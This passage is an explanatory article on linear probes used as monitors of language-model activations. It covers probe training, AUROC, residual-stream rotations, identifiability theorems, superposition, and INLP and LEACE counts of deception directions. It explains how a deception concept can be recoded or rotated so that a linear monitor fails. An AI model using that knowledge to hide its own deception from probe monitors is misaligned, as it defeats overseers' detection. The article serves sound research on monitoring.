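# How a model can encode one concept in many interchangeable ways, and what that means for probes

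## What is a probe, and when does a model encode a concept?

A probe is a small classifier that takes a neural network's internal activity as input and predicts a property of whatever the network is processing. Researchers train the probe on labelled examples after the network has been trained, and leave the network unchanged. The method comes from the study of language. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces it to work from 2015 on whether the vectors that represent words carry information about grammar and meaning.

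Developers have since taken up probes as monitors, which run alongside a model in use and flag concepts such as toxicity, deception or requests for help with hacking. A concept here is any property of the input or of the model's state that can be labeled. Part of the appeal of probes is that they can add almost no computation, because they work on numbers the model has already computed (Tillman and Mossing, 2025, *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*). *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes usefully complement text-only classifiers for catching cyber-misuse of Google's Gemini models, though keeping either kind of detector accurate on unfamiliar inputs remains hard.

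### Activations and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, that is, a list of numbers. A stack of layers then processes these vectors. Every layer has two parts: attention, which brings information to a token position from that position and the ones before it, and a feed-forward network (often called an MLP), which works on each position separately. Both parts add their output to the vector already there instead of replacing it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. At a given token position, after layer ℓ, it has the value

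h⁽ℓ⁾ = h⁽⁰⁾ + Δ⁽¹⁾ + Δ⁽²⁾ + … + Δ⁽ℓ⁾

where h⁽⁰⁾ is the token's starting vector and Δ⁽ᵏ⁾ is everything that layer k added at that position. The vector h at one layer and one token position is an activation. To give an idea of the quantities, the model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, so a text of 100 tokens produces 3,200 activations with 4,096 coordinates each.

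Probes for properties of a whole text are often placed at the last token position. Each position can attend only to itself and earlier ones, so only the last has access to the whole input. The residual stream is a sensible place to probe because, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) explains, the parts of a transformer pass information between layers and positions only through it. Apart from a rescaling step, each layer takes its input from the stream through a linear map, which computes weighted sums of the coordinates. A weighted sum is therefore a reasonable first guess at what later layers can pick up.

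### Training a linear probe

A linear probe is a classifier built on one such weighted sum. Tillman and Mossing, at OpenAI, followed the usual procedure. They took passages that experts had labelled for several kinds of restricted content, such as harassment, ran each through a version of GPT-4o, and saved the residual-stream activations at several evenly spaced layers. A passage yields one activation vector per token, but the probe takes a single vector, so they used either the last token's activation or the largest value of each coordinate across the passage. Averaging over the tokens worked substantially worse than using the last one. They kept a fifth of the passages for testing and trained on the rest.

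The training method was logistic regression. The probe has one weight for each coordinate of the activation, collected in a vector w, and a constant b. Its score for an activation h is

score = w·h + b = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b

and the function p = 1/(1 + e^(−score)) turns the score into a probability between 0 and 1. Training searches for the w and b that make the probabilities fit the labels: it minimises the sum of −log p over the positive examples and −log(1 − p) over the negative ones, usually with a penalty on large weights. To classify a new activation, the probe compares the score with a threshold. A threshold of 0 corresponds to a probability of one half.

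The test on held-out examples is necessary because a linear probe with many weights can fit almost any set of labels. In d dimensions, some linear probe will correctly separate any d + 1 points, whatever their labels, unless the points are specially aligned. Tillman and Mossing's moderation set has 2,610 passages. In a model with 4,096 coordinates, an unpenalised probe could classify all of them correctly even with labels assigned by coin toss, but it would be right only half the time on new passages. Researchers call a concept linearly decodable when some linear probe predicts it better than chance on examples it did not train on. Stricter studies also subtract the score of a probe trained on random labels.

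We can follow the whole calculation with two coordinates. Suppose training has produced w = (2, −1) and b = −1, and we have six held-out examples, three deceptive statements and three honest ones.

| Label | Activation h | Score 2h₁ − h₂ − 1 | Probability of "deceptive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| deceptive | (1.5, 0.5) | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| deceptive | (1.0, 0.6) | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| deceptive | (0.7, 0.6) | −0.2 | 0.45 |
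| honest | (0.8, 0.5) | 0.1 | 0.52 |
| honest | (0.4, 0.4) | −0.6 | 0.35 |
| honest | (0.5, 1.0) | −1.0 | 0.27 |

For the activation (1.5, 0.5), the score is 2 × 1.5 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5. This is above 0, so the probe correctly classifies the statement as deceptive. It classifies four of the six statements correctly. The line 2h₁ − h₂ = 1 separates the two classifications, and the score is proportional to an activation's signed distance from that line.

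Moving the first activation from (1.5, 0.5) to (2.5, 2.5) is a large change, but the score stays at 1.5 because the move is parallel to the boundary. A linear probe's output depends only on the activation's projection onto the direction of w, so movement at right angles to w doesn't change it. There is one independent direction of such movement in two dimensions, and there are 4,095 in a space with 4,096 coordinates. A nonlinear probe, such as a quadratic function or a small neural network, has a curved boundary and can respond to combinations of coordinates that no single weighted sum captures.

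Accuracy depends on the threshold. At −0.4 instead of 0, the probe above would get five of the six examples right with the same w. Many papers therefore report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. The six examples form nine such pairs, and the deceptive statement scores higher in all but one (−0.2 against 0.1), so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. The AUROC doesn't measure performance at any particular threshold. This matters for monitors, because a detector that screens millions of messages needs a threshold at which false alarms are rare, and two probes with equal AUROC can catch very different shares of the true cases at that threshold.

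AUROC also helps in choosing among probes, since the best layer isn't known in advance. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) uses probes to detect whether a model is being tested or in real use. Instead of using logistic regression, it sets w to the mean difference, which is the average activation of the positive examples minus that of the negative ones. It builds a probe for each of 80 layers on each of six datasets, 480 in total, and keeps the one with the highest AUROC for each dataset.

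### Three claims in one word

"The model encodes deception" is ambiguous, so people who agree on every measurement can still disagree about whether it is true. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) sorts the ways philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists use "representation", and its distinctions apply directly here. An activation may contain information about a concept, it may hold that information in a format that a given kind of reader can use, and the model may actually use it.

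An activation only has to depend statistically on a concept to contain information about it. Someone who knew the activation could then, in principle, guess the concept better than someone who did not. Baker and colleagues remark that, in this sense, a person's heart rate represents their excitement. This requirement is especially easy to meet inside a network, because the input text already contains all the information about itself that later layers will have. The layers can preserve, lose or rearrange that information, but they cannot add to it.

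Rearranging information makes a concept readable. The signals leaving the retina contain enough information to identify the object a person is looking at, but a simple weighted sum can identify it only after several further stages of visual processing. Whether information is readable also depends on the reader, and theorists have defined this dependence exactly for specified families of probes. Baker and colleagues compare an encrypted file, which represents its original contents only for those who have the key and the means to decrypt it. "A linear probe can read X at layer 20" is likewise a claim about what a particular reader can extract, and a successful test on held-out examples is direct evidence for it.

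A model uses information when its later computation, and in the end its output, causally depends on that information. A probe cannot establish this because it is not part of the model's computation. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of the field that tries to reverse-engineer neural networks, therefore recommends probes only as a source of hypotheses about causes. To test whether a model uses the information, researchers intervene by changing or removing it inside the model, then check whether the model's behaviour changes as expected.

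Within a single network, a probe can read a concept well from activations the model doesn't use and poorly from activations it does use. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained a vision transformer, whose tokens are patches of an image, to count black shapes on a grid. They trained linear probes to predict the total count from the activations of patches that contained a shape. They also copied these activations from a run on one image into a run on another to see whether the model's answer changed. In the last layers, the probes read the count with more than 90% accuracy, but copying the activations had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, the probes read the count only weakly, but copying a shape's activation from a two-shape image into the run on a one-shape image changed the answer from 1 to 2, even though that shape was in both images. The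 middle-layer activations probably hold only a rough count, since in images with three or four shapes the copied activations often moved the answer only part of the way. The probes' weak results there may therefore be due as much to coarse information as to a format that is hard for a linear probe to read.

Transformers trained on strings of symbols show the same gap between what a probe can read and what the model uses. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer models to complete strings of nested brackets. A linear probe could read how many brackets were open at each point, with a correlation of about 0.67 between predicted and true values on the harder versions of the task. Removing the direction the probe had found did not lower accuracy, while blocking the attention link from a closing bracket to its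 partner lowered accuracy on distant pairs by about 97 percentage points. However, other interventions indicated that the directions the probes had found help to compute that link. The conclusion that the model did not use these directions therefore depended on the intervention, much as a conclusion that a concept is not readable depends on the probe.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe, which comes closer to a practical monitor. They broke the probe down into simpler internal features of a language model and found that the features most closely aligned with the probe's weights need not be the ones that drive the model's answers. A monitor can still work by reading a by-product of deception that the model never uses, as long as the two occur together.

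### When a probe finds nothing

If a linear probe succeeds on new examples, the activation contains information about the concept in a form that a linear function can extract. A failure shows only that this kind of probe, trained on these examples, did not find the concept at this layer and token position. Early studies often concluded more than that from a failure. Belinkov quotes one that took low accuracy as a sign that the hidden state does not represent the information, and another that drew the same inference but added that the property might be present in a form that isn't useful. Baker and colleagues point out that any failed decoding tests two hypotheses together, one about what information is present and one about its format, so the failure alone doesn't show which is wrong.

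In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to distinguish deceptive from non-deceptive arguments written by Llama and Qwen models, two families of openly available language models. The probes reached 70 to 80% accuracy on models above 7 billion parameters, and more than 90% on the versions trained for step-by-step reasoning. On models of 1.5 billion parameters, they did no better than chance. That could mean that models this small don't encode which answers are wrong, or that they encode it in a form a linear probe doesn't detect.

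When a linear monitor doesn't detect a concept, the concept may be absent, or the model may encode it in a form or place that the monitor doesn't read. A model can encode a concept along several directions at once or nonlinearly, and the encoding can change from layer to layer, with different inputs, or as training continues.

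## Why can one concept be stored in different ways without changing the model's behaviour?

A network's activations affect its output only through the weights that process them. If the activations change and those weights change to match, the output stays the same. Suppose a network multiplies an activation h by a weight matrix W. Choose any invertible matrix A, that is, one whose effect another matrix, A⁻¹, can undo. Now replace h by Ah and W by WA⁻¹. The product is

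(WA⁻¹)(Ah) = W(A⁻¹A)h = Wh

so the later layers receive exactly the numbers they received before. Making the change takes nothing more than editing weights: if the layer below computed h as Vx, it computes Ah once its weights are AV. Nobody could tell the two networks apart from their inputs and outputs.

However, the concept's representation has changed. If the mean difference between deceptive and honest examples was m, it is now Am. To give each example the same score as before, a linear probe with weights w must use new weights w′ = (A⁻¹)ᵀw, where ᵀ means exchanging rows and columns. Then w′·(Ah) = w·h for every activation h.

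### A quarter turn in two dimensions

The deception probe in the earlier worked example had weights (2, −1) and b = −1. Let A be a quarter turn, which sends (h₁, h₂) to (−h₂, h₁), and suppose the next layer computes 3h₁ + h₂, so that W = (3, 1). For the deceptive statement at (1.5, 0.5), the numbers change like this:

| | Before the turn | After the turn |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | (1.5, 0.5) | (−0.5, 1.5) |
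| Next layer's weights | (3, 1) | (−1, 3) |
| Next layer's output | 5 | 5 |
| Score from the old probe, weights (2, −1) | 1.5 | −3.5 |
| Score from a turned probe, weights (1, 2) | – | 1.5 |

The old probe now gives all six statements in the example a negative score, so it classifies them all as honest. Its AUROC falls from 0.89 to 0.28 (counting a tie as half), which is worse than guessing. A probe trained on the turned activations can reach 0.89 again, since the weights (1, 2) give every statement its original score.

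Rotations preserve lengths and angles, but most other invertible matrices do not, so their effect on a probe's scores depends on how the probe is built. Suppose A doubles the first coordinate, h₁, and leaves the second, h₂, unchanged. A mean difference of (1, 1) becomes (2, 1), but a probe with weights (1, 1) keeps its scores only if its weights become (½, 1). A probe that uses the mean difference as its weights therefore computes h₁ + h₂ before the change and 4h₁ + h₂ after it, and may rank the examples differently. Logistic regression without a penalty gives the same scores before and after the change, but a penalty on large weights can make them differ.

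### Which changes a transformer permits

The residual stream has less freedom than a single pair of weight matrices, because a transformer rescales its activations before each attention and feed-forward block. Many current models use RMSNorm, which divides an activation by its length, up to a constant factor. A rotation preserves length, so rotating before or after the rescaling gives the same result. Stretching one coordinate changes the lengths of different activations by different factors, and no fixed weights downstream can correct for that. Apart from an overall change of scale, the allowed transformations are therefore essentially the orthogonal matrices, which are rotations with or without a reflection. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento et al., 2024) proves that any orthogonal matrix can be applied to the residual stream throughout an RMSNorm transformer, with the weights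 adjusted to match, without changing the model's output.

Since the residual stream is a running sum, every term in it needs the same rotation. Ashkboos and colleagues apply Q to the token vectors and to each layer's output weights, and they apply Qᵀ, which undoes the rotation, to each layer's input weights and to the final readout. The nonlinear functions inside the layers are unaffected because, as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the input weights cancel the rotation before the nonlinear function acts, and the output weights restore it afterwards. Some models use LayerNorm, which subtracts the average of the coordinates and so treats the direction in which all coordinates are equal differently from other directions. For those models, Ashkboos and colleagues first move the subtraction into the neighbouring weights.

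A rotation of a 4,096-dimensional space has about 8.4 million adjustable numbers (4,096 × 4,095 / 2), so a huge number of different sets of weights compute the same function. Ashkboos and colleagues used this symmetry to shrink models such as the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. They rotated the activations to line up with their directions of greatest variation, then removed the directions with the least. This cut up to 25% of Llama 2's parameters and kept 99% of its performance on tasks for which it saw no examples. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) extends the symmetry from rotations to maps into a larger space, which produce a wider model that computes the same function.

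A single rotation of the whole residual stream turns every concept's direction at every layer in the same way, and preserves the angle between any two directions. It therefore cannot explain why a concept's direction differs between layers of the same model.

### When two models give identical scores

So far we have built copies of one model. Conversely, Lee and Kondor (2026) prove in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* that if two models behave identically, an invertible linear map relates their final hidden states, even if the models differ in architecture and training.

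Let γ(x) and γ\*(x) be the final hidden states of the two models for an input x, each with d coordinates. Let Λ and Λ\* be their readout matrices, with one row for each possible output token. The models' scores for the tokens are then Λγ(x) and Λ\*γ\*(x). The theorem has three conditions:

- The two models' scores agree exactly on every input in the comparison.
- Both readout matrices have rank d, so that any change in a hidden state changes some score.
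- The first model's hidden states span all d dimensions.

Under these conditions there is exactly one invertible matrix B for which γ\*(x) = Bγ(x) on every input. Because Λ\* has rank d, some matrix L satisfies LΛ\* = I, the identity. Multiplying both sides of Λ\*γ\*(x) = Λγ(x) by L gives γ\*(x) = LΛγ(x), so B = LΛ. Substituting this back gives Λ\*Bγ(x) = Λγ(x), and since the hidden states span the space, Λ\*B = Λ. B is invertible because otherwise Λ would have rank below d, which the second condition rules out. B is unique because a linear map is determined by its values on a spanning set.

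If the readout also adds a constant to each score, the map between hidden states can include a shift. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) had already established a closely related result. The rank condition is mild for language models. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that GPT-2 has about 50,000 output tokens and far fewer hidden-state coordinates. *All or None* (2024) works out a looser equivalence that still holds when the conditions fail or the two hidden states have different dimensions.

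The theorem means that a concept is linearly decodable from the final hidden states of both models or of neither. If a linear probe w decodes the concept in one model, (B⁻¹)ᵀw decodes it in the other with the same score on every input. Lee and Kondor also ask which nonlinear families of probes have the same property.

No two separately trained models agree exactly, but Lee and Kondor also prove an approximate version. If the two models' score vectors differ by at most ε (root mean square), some linear map takes one model's hidden states to the other's with an error of at most ε/σ, where σ measures how strongly the second readout responds to the direction it responds to least. With ε = 0.1 and σ = 0.5, the error is at most 0.2, but with σ = 0.01 the bound is 10 and may be useless.

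Near-agreement in probabilities is a much weaker condition. Nielsen and colleagues construct pairs of models whose output probabilities are arbitrarily close but whose hidden states are not related by any linear map. This is possible because a confident model's probabilities barely depend on how it scores the unlikely options. Scores of (20, 0, −5) and (20, −5, 0) for three tokens both give the first token a probability above 0.99999999, yet they rank the other two in opposite orders. The same effect appears in practice. Some pairs of classifiers that Nielsen and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, performed similarly well but had clearly dissimilar hidden states. In their experiments on synthetic data, wider networks ended up more alike.

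### Recoding in the middle layers

The readout theorem does not apply to middle layers, because its proof depends on a linear readout directly after the hidden state, and middle layers are followed by nonlinear layers. Two models can give identical scores after quite different intermediate computations. Lee and Kondor expect middle layers to have weaker, richer or only approximate symmetries, and leave finding them to future work.

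A middle layer can be recoded, even nonlinearly, without changing the model's behaviour, as long as later layers undo the recoding before using the result. For example, suppose deception (c) and plural (p) are unrelated concepts, each equal to +1 or −1 half the time. One model stores the pair as (c, p) and another stores it as (c·p, p). The second encoding loses no information, because multiplying its two coordinates gives c·p·p = c. But it puts the deceptive examples at two opposite corners of a square and the honest ones at the other two, so any linear probe for deception has an AUROC of exactly 0.5.

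Undoing the recoding uses some of the model's capacity. If x and y are each +1 or −1, their product xy equals |x + y| − 1. Two neurons of the common type that outputs max(0, s) can compute an absolute value, so two neurons in a feed-forward layer can recover c. Attention reads the stream through linear maps, so it cannot use c directly until a feed-forward layer has recovered it, which also uses some of the model's depth. A feed-forward layer in a large model has thousands of neurons and can easily spare two for one concept, but doing this for every concept would leave much less capacity for everything else.

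### Room for many directions

High-dimensional space also has room for far more directions than dimensions if the directions only need to be nearly at right angles. If we choose the axes so that one of two random unit vectors in d dimensions is (1, 0, …, 0), their cosine is the first coordinate of the other vector. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1 and are equal on average, so the average squared cosine is 1/d and the typical size of the cosine is 1/√d. In 4,096 dimensions that is 1/64, or about 0.016, an angle of roughly 89 degrees. Among the 1.25 billion pairs formed by 50,000 random directions in this space, the expected number with a cosine beyond ±0.1 is only about 0.2.

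The superposition hypothesis is the proposal that networks use this room to store more features than they have dimensions. Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models*, write an activation as

h = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + fₙvₙ + noise

where each vₖ is a unit vector, fₖ is the strength of feature k, and n is larger than the dimension d. Projecting h onto v₁ gives f₁ plus interference, which is every other feature's strength multiplied by its cosine with v₁. With random directions in 4,096 dimensions and 50 other features active at strength 1, the interference has a typical size of √50/64, or 0.11, and f₁ remains easy to read. If 50,000 were active at once, it would be about 3.5 and would drown the signal. Superposition therefore depends on most features being inactive most of the time.

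Nearly orthogonal concept directions are weak evidence about how a model organises its concepts. Several studies treated right angles between the directions of unrelated concepts as a sign of meaningful structure. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that later work weakened this interpretation by observing that even random concepts are almost orthogonal in a model's representation space.

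### Other models, extra copies and later training

The rotation argument compares different models. A single trained model has one set of weights, so each of its concepts is in a definite place, where a probe trained on its activations can look for it. The existence of a rotated version of the model matters when a probe trained on one model is used on another, but it doesn't make a concept harder for a newly trained linear probe to find.

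One model can also hold several encodings of a concept at the same time. A layer has enough spare room to write the concept's value along two nearly orthogonal directions, u and v, and later layers can read either one or take half of the signal from each. If someone removes u, a probe can still read the concept along v. Neither the rotation argument nor the readout theorem implies that trained models contain such copies, so finding out how many a particular model has requires experiments on that model.

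A concept's encoding can be rotated without changing the model's behaviour, but this does not mean that further training will rotate it. The loss is the same for every rotated copy of a model, so the gradient has no component along the path from one copy to the next. The symmetry itself therefore does not cause the encoding to rotate. If a concept's direction does rotate during further training, the change must come from something else, such as new data, a new objective or the details of the optimiser.

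### What draws training towards linear encodings

Several influences favour simple linear encodings, most directly the linear readout. The difference between a model's scores for "queen" and "king" is h·(g(queen) − g(king)), where h is the final hidden state and g(queen) is the row of the readout matrix for "queen". This difference is also the logarithm of the ratio between the two words' probabilities. If the gender of the ruler in a text determines that ratio, a linear probe can read the gender from the final hidden state. Every attention and feed-forward part also begins with a linear map, which favours linear encodings in earlier layers, though less strongly.

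Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, ask why the same direction should separate "king" from "queen" and "man" from "woman". In their simplified model of language, a text determines some binary concepts and leaves others open. Suppose a model has learned that, whenever gender is open, the odds of male against female don't depend on the other concepts. Then g(king) − g(queen) and g(man) − g(woman) must have the same dot product with the hidden state of every such text, so they have the same component in every direction those hidden states span.

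Real language seldom has such uniform odds, so Jiang and colleagues add an argument about gradient descent. When a text settles the gender, training pushes the wrong word's probability towards zero, so the difference in scores must keep growing. For a simplified part of the training problem, they prove that the difference vectors of all such word pairs then converge on the single direction that separates the two groups of texts by the widest margin. In simulations with three to seven concepts, the average cosines were between 0.97 and 1.00. In Llama 2 the alignment was only partial, though vectors for the same concept were more alike than vectors for different ones.

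Lee and colleagues stress that this theory covers only the last layer, since it treats the model as a readout applied to the final hidden state. Their survey lists linear encodings of sentiment, truthfulness and geographical position in other layers too, but also circular encodings of days of the week.

Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, follow hidden layers during training. They consider objects with a shape and a colour, and measure the direction for shape once among the red objects and once among the blue ones. The cosine α between these two directions is 1 when the encoding of shape is perfectly linear in their sense. For a two-layer linear network whose readout stays at its optimum, they show that training ends at

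α = (1 − √(νₓν_y)) / (1 + √(νₓν_y))

where νₓ is the strength of the interaction between shape and colour in the inputs, relative to the strength of shape alone, and ν_y is the same ratio in the training targets. If νₓ = 1 and ν_y = 0.25, α ends at 0.33. With ν_y = 0.01 it ends at 0.82, and with ν_y = 0 it reaches 1. Clean labels made by hand have a ν_y near zero. The next word in a text is a noisier target, so a language model need not reach perfect alignment.

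More layers raise α when the targets are better aligned than the inputs. Nonlinear functions lower it, as Yang and colleagues prove for two kinds of function in very wide networks. They tested this on Gemma 4 E2B, an open language model, by replacing the nonlinear function in the last feed-forward part with one that leaves its input unchanged. Alignment rose for all 18 language pairs they examined, such as English and Spanish, but linear probes improved on new examples by only about one percentage point on average. The tendency to encode concepts linearly therefore varies in strength, and linear encodings can take time to form. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) describes a small model in which a linear encoding of truth appeared abruptly after about a million examples, long after the model had memorised its training facts perfectly. According to the paper, nobody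 yet understands well why linear encodings arise in hidden layers.

The optimiser narrows this freedom further by affecting which of the equivalent solutions training reaches. With plain gradient descent, starting from a rotated copy of a model rotates the whole training run. Adam, a widely used optimiser, does not have this property, because it rescales each coordinate of the gradient by that coordinate's recent size. Its first step keeps only the signs, so a gradient of (3, 4) gives a step proportional to (1, 1). If the axes are rotated so that the gradient becomes (5, 0), the step is proportional to (1, 0), whereas rotating the original step would give one proportional to (1.4, −0.2).

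In *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, Singh (2026) trained pairs of transformers that initially computed the same function but differed by a rotation of the attention-determining weights inside each head. Under Adam, the two models diverged at the first step, and by the end of training the matrices that determine where they attend differed by 56% in relative size. The rotation leaves the residual stream unchanged, so the experiment does not measure how far a concept's direction in the stream would move. But Adam also rescales the weights that read from and write to the stream in the same way, and Singh cites earlier work in which Adam trained transformers less well after their parameters were randomly rotated.

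## How many linear directions carry one concept?

One way to test how many directions carry a concept in a trained model is to find one with a probe, remove it from the activations and train a new probe on what is left. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) turned this test into a procedure called iterative nullspace projection (INLP) in *Null It Out*. They wanted to remove information such as gender from word vectors, and others have since used INLP to count directions.

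### Removing one direction after another

For a yes/no concept, INLP works as follows:

1. Train a linear probe on labelled activations and scale its weights to a unit vector w.
2. Remove the component along w from every activation, so that h becomes h − (w·h)w. The old probe now gives every activation the same score.
3. Train a new probe on the changed activations. If it beats chance, go back to step 2 with the new weights.
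4. Stop when a new probe does no better than chance. The INLP count is the number of directions removed.

Each new direction is at right angles to all the earlier ones because the activations no longer vary along them. If the concept has more than two values, the probe has several weight vectors, so a round can remove several directions.

Ravfogel and colleagues tried this on the vectors of 7,500 strongly male-associated words, 7,500 strongly female-associated words and 7,500 neutral ones. Before INLP, a linear classifier separated the two genders with 100% accuracy. After 35 rounds its accuracy was 49.3%, though a small neural network still reached 85.0%. They concluded that dozens to hundreds of orthogonal directions span the "gender subspace". This is strange because they had chosen and labeled every word by its projection onto a single direction, the difference between the vectors for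 "he" and "she".

Boxo and colleagues used INLP to count directions for deception in six Qwen 2.5 models, including two DeepSeek versions trained for reasoning. They found about 20 directions in Qwen 3B and nearly 100 in DeepSeek 7B and Qwen 14B. Each model wrote arguments for right and wrong answers to multiple-choice exam questions, which had been screened for how persuasively someone could argue for each option. The probes used the activation at the last token.

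The data limit what we can conclude from these directions. Boxo and colleagues acknowledge that a model arguing for a wrong answer on request may not be deceiving anyone in the ordinary sense, and that the prompts strongly shape what it writes. A probe could also succeed by detecting features that accompany such arguments, such as weaker evidence or unusual wording. If several of these features had their own directions, they would all add to the count. The probes on the larger models were also more accurate at the start, so their accuracy had further to fall before reaching chance. The main text reports no control that removes the same number of random directions.

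### Equal means

A theorem in *LEACE* (2023) seems to contradict counts of 20 or 100. Under the theorem, no linear probe can achieve a lower expected loss than a constant guess exactly when all classes have the same mean activation. This holds for every loss that is convex in the probe's score, including the logistic regression loss. A yes/no concept has only two class means, which differ along a single direction, so subtracting a suitable multiple of one fixed vector from each activation is enough to remove all the linear information. A concept with k values needs at most k − 1 such vectors.

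One half of the proof uses the convexity of the loss. Let m₊ and m₋ be the mean activations of the deceptive and honest examples. The average loss on the deceptive examples is at least the loss at their average score, w·m₊ + b, and the same holds for the honest examples with m₋. If the means coincide, so do the average scores, and a probe that always outputs this shared score does at least as well as the original probe.

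For the other half, start with the best constant guess, which gives every example the probability p, the share of deceptive examples in the data. At that point, the gradient of the average logistic loss with respect to the weights is

−p(1 − p)(m₊ − m₋)

If the means m₊ and m₋ differ, the gradient is not zero, so moving the weights slightly along m₊ − m₋ lowers the loss. Some linear probe therefore beats the constant guess.

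The theorem is about loss, and *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a linear score can have an AUROC other than 0.5 even when the class means are equal. Suppose every honest statement scores 0, three-quarters of deceptive statements score 1, and the rest score −3. Both classes have a mean of 0, yet the AUROC is 0.75, and a threshold of 0.5 classifies seven in eight statements correctly if the classes are equally common. Logistic regression would not find this score, because its loss is lowest when the output is constant.

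### One carrier, two rounds

A concept can take several rounds of INLP to remove, even when one step could remove it, as an example with two coordinates shows. The two classes are equally common, with means (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and independent, normally distributed noise of variance 1 in x₁ and 4 in x₂. The best linear probe weights each coordinate by its signal divided by its noise variance, which gives (1, ¼), or (4, 1) after scaling. The difference in score between a random positive example and a random negative one then has mean 10 and variance 40, so the AUROC is Φ(10/√40) = 0.94, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

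INLP now projects out (4, 1). Each activation keeps only its component along (1, −4), but a second probe can still read the concept from it with an AUROC of Φ(6/√130) = 0.70. A second projection leaves nothing at all, so the INLP count is two. The formula in *LEACE* gives a different map:

x → (x₁ − x₂)(1/5, −4/5)

This sends both class means to (0, 0) in one step, because x₁ equals x₂ in each of them.

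| Change to the activations | Mean of the positive class | Best linear AUROC left | Average squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1) | 0.94 | 0 |
| Project out (4, 1) | (−0.18, 0.71) | 0.70 | 2.6 |
| Project out (4, 1), then (1, −4) | (0, 0) | 0.50 | 7.0 |
| Project out (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 0.50 | 4.5 |
| LEACE map | (0, 0) | 0.50 | 3.6 |

The LEACE map changes the activations less than any other linear map that makes the means equal, hence the name "least-squares concept erasure".

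The reason for the two counts becomes clear if we define u = 4x₁ + x₂ and v = x₁ − x₂. Every activation is then

x = (u/5)(1, 1) + (v/5)(1, −4)

Here u is the best probe's score. The other number, v, has mean 0 in both classes, and its noise is independent of the noise in u, so v carries no information about the concept. Only u carries the concept, and it lies along (1, 1). The best weights for reading u are (4, 1), because they cancel v. The LEACE map sets u to 0 and leaves v unchanged. INLP instead subtracts a vector along the reading direction, (4, 1), even though u lies along (1, 1). This leaves a mixture proportional to −3u + 17v, and the second probe gets its 0.70 from the remaining u.

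The reading direction and the mean difference coincide if the noise is equally strong in all directions. In real activations, the noise is much stronger in some directions than in others, so INLP can need many rounds to remove a concept even when only one direction carries it.

Limited data increase the number of directions counted, even when the noise is equal. Suppose a concept lies along one direction in 4,096 dimensions, and the class means are two noise standard deviations apart. A mean-difference probe trained on 1,000 examples, half from each class, would have a cosine of only about 0.44 with the true direction, because small errors in 4,096 coordinates add up. Removing the probe's direction would leave about 90% of the true mean difference for a probe trained on new examples to find. The error grows with the width of the residual stream, which may partly explain why Boxo and colleagues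 counted more directions in larger models. LEACE is also affected, because its guarantee holds for the data used to fit the map but not automatically for new data, as He and colleagues note.

In practice the two methods can differ by hundreds of dimensions. *LEACE* compares them on 18 parts of speech in BERT, an older language model. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions, while the LEACE map removed 17. Even after the INLP rounds, a probe could still do better than always guessing the most common part of speech. The choice of method also changed where the concept appeared to matter most, since INLP damaged BERT's word predictions most at layer 6 and the LEACE map did so at layer 11.

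### What the counts measure

The theorem gives one direction for every yes/no concept, however the model stores it, because the label has two values. That number is therefore not a measurement of the model, and neither is the two from INLP.

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) considers an activation h = (y, y), which contains two exact copies of a yes/no concept y. If INLP's first probe uses only the first coordinate, projecting it out leaves (0, y), and a second probe reads y perfectly, so the count is two. But a probe trained with the usual penalty on large weights would use both coordinates equally. Projecting out its direction, (1, 1), removes both copies and gives a count of one. INLP can therefore count one direction when there are two exact copies, and it can also count two when there is only a single carrier.

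An INLP count is the number of successive probes, of a given type and trained on given data, that can still read the concept after the earlier probes' directions have been removed. A high count shows that a monitor that reads one direction could have read many others instead. It doesn't show how many dimensions the concept occupies, how many copies of it the model holds, how many directions the model uses, or whether the directions would work on other datasets.

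Removing all linear information about a concept from a dataset can also leave some in subsets of the data. He et al. used LEACE on the outputs of image models to hide whether a chest X-ray showed a chest tube, which is strongly associated with a diagnosis of collapsed lung. A probe could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. They prove that this must happen whenever the two labels are associated and the diagnosis remains linearly readable. Let μ₁ and μ₀ be the mean activations for patients with and without the diagnosis, and let β be the difference in how common the diagnosis is among patients with and without a tube. If the tube made no difference to the mean within either diagnosis group, the overall means for patients with and without a tube would differ by β(μ₁ − μ₀), which is not zero under these conditions. A map that keeps the diagnosis linearly readable can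 therefore equalise the means overall or within each diagnosis group, but not both.

### Many neurons, one direction

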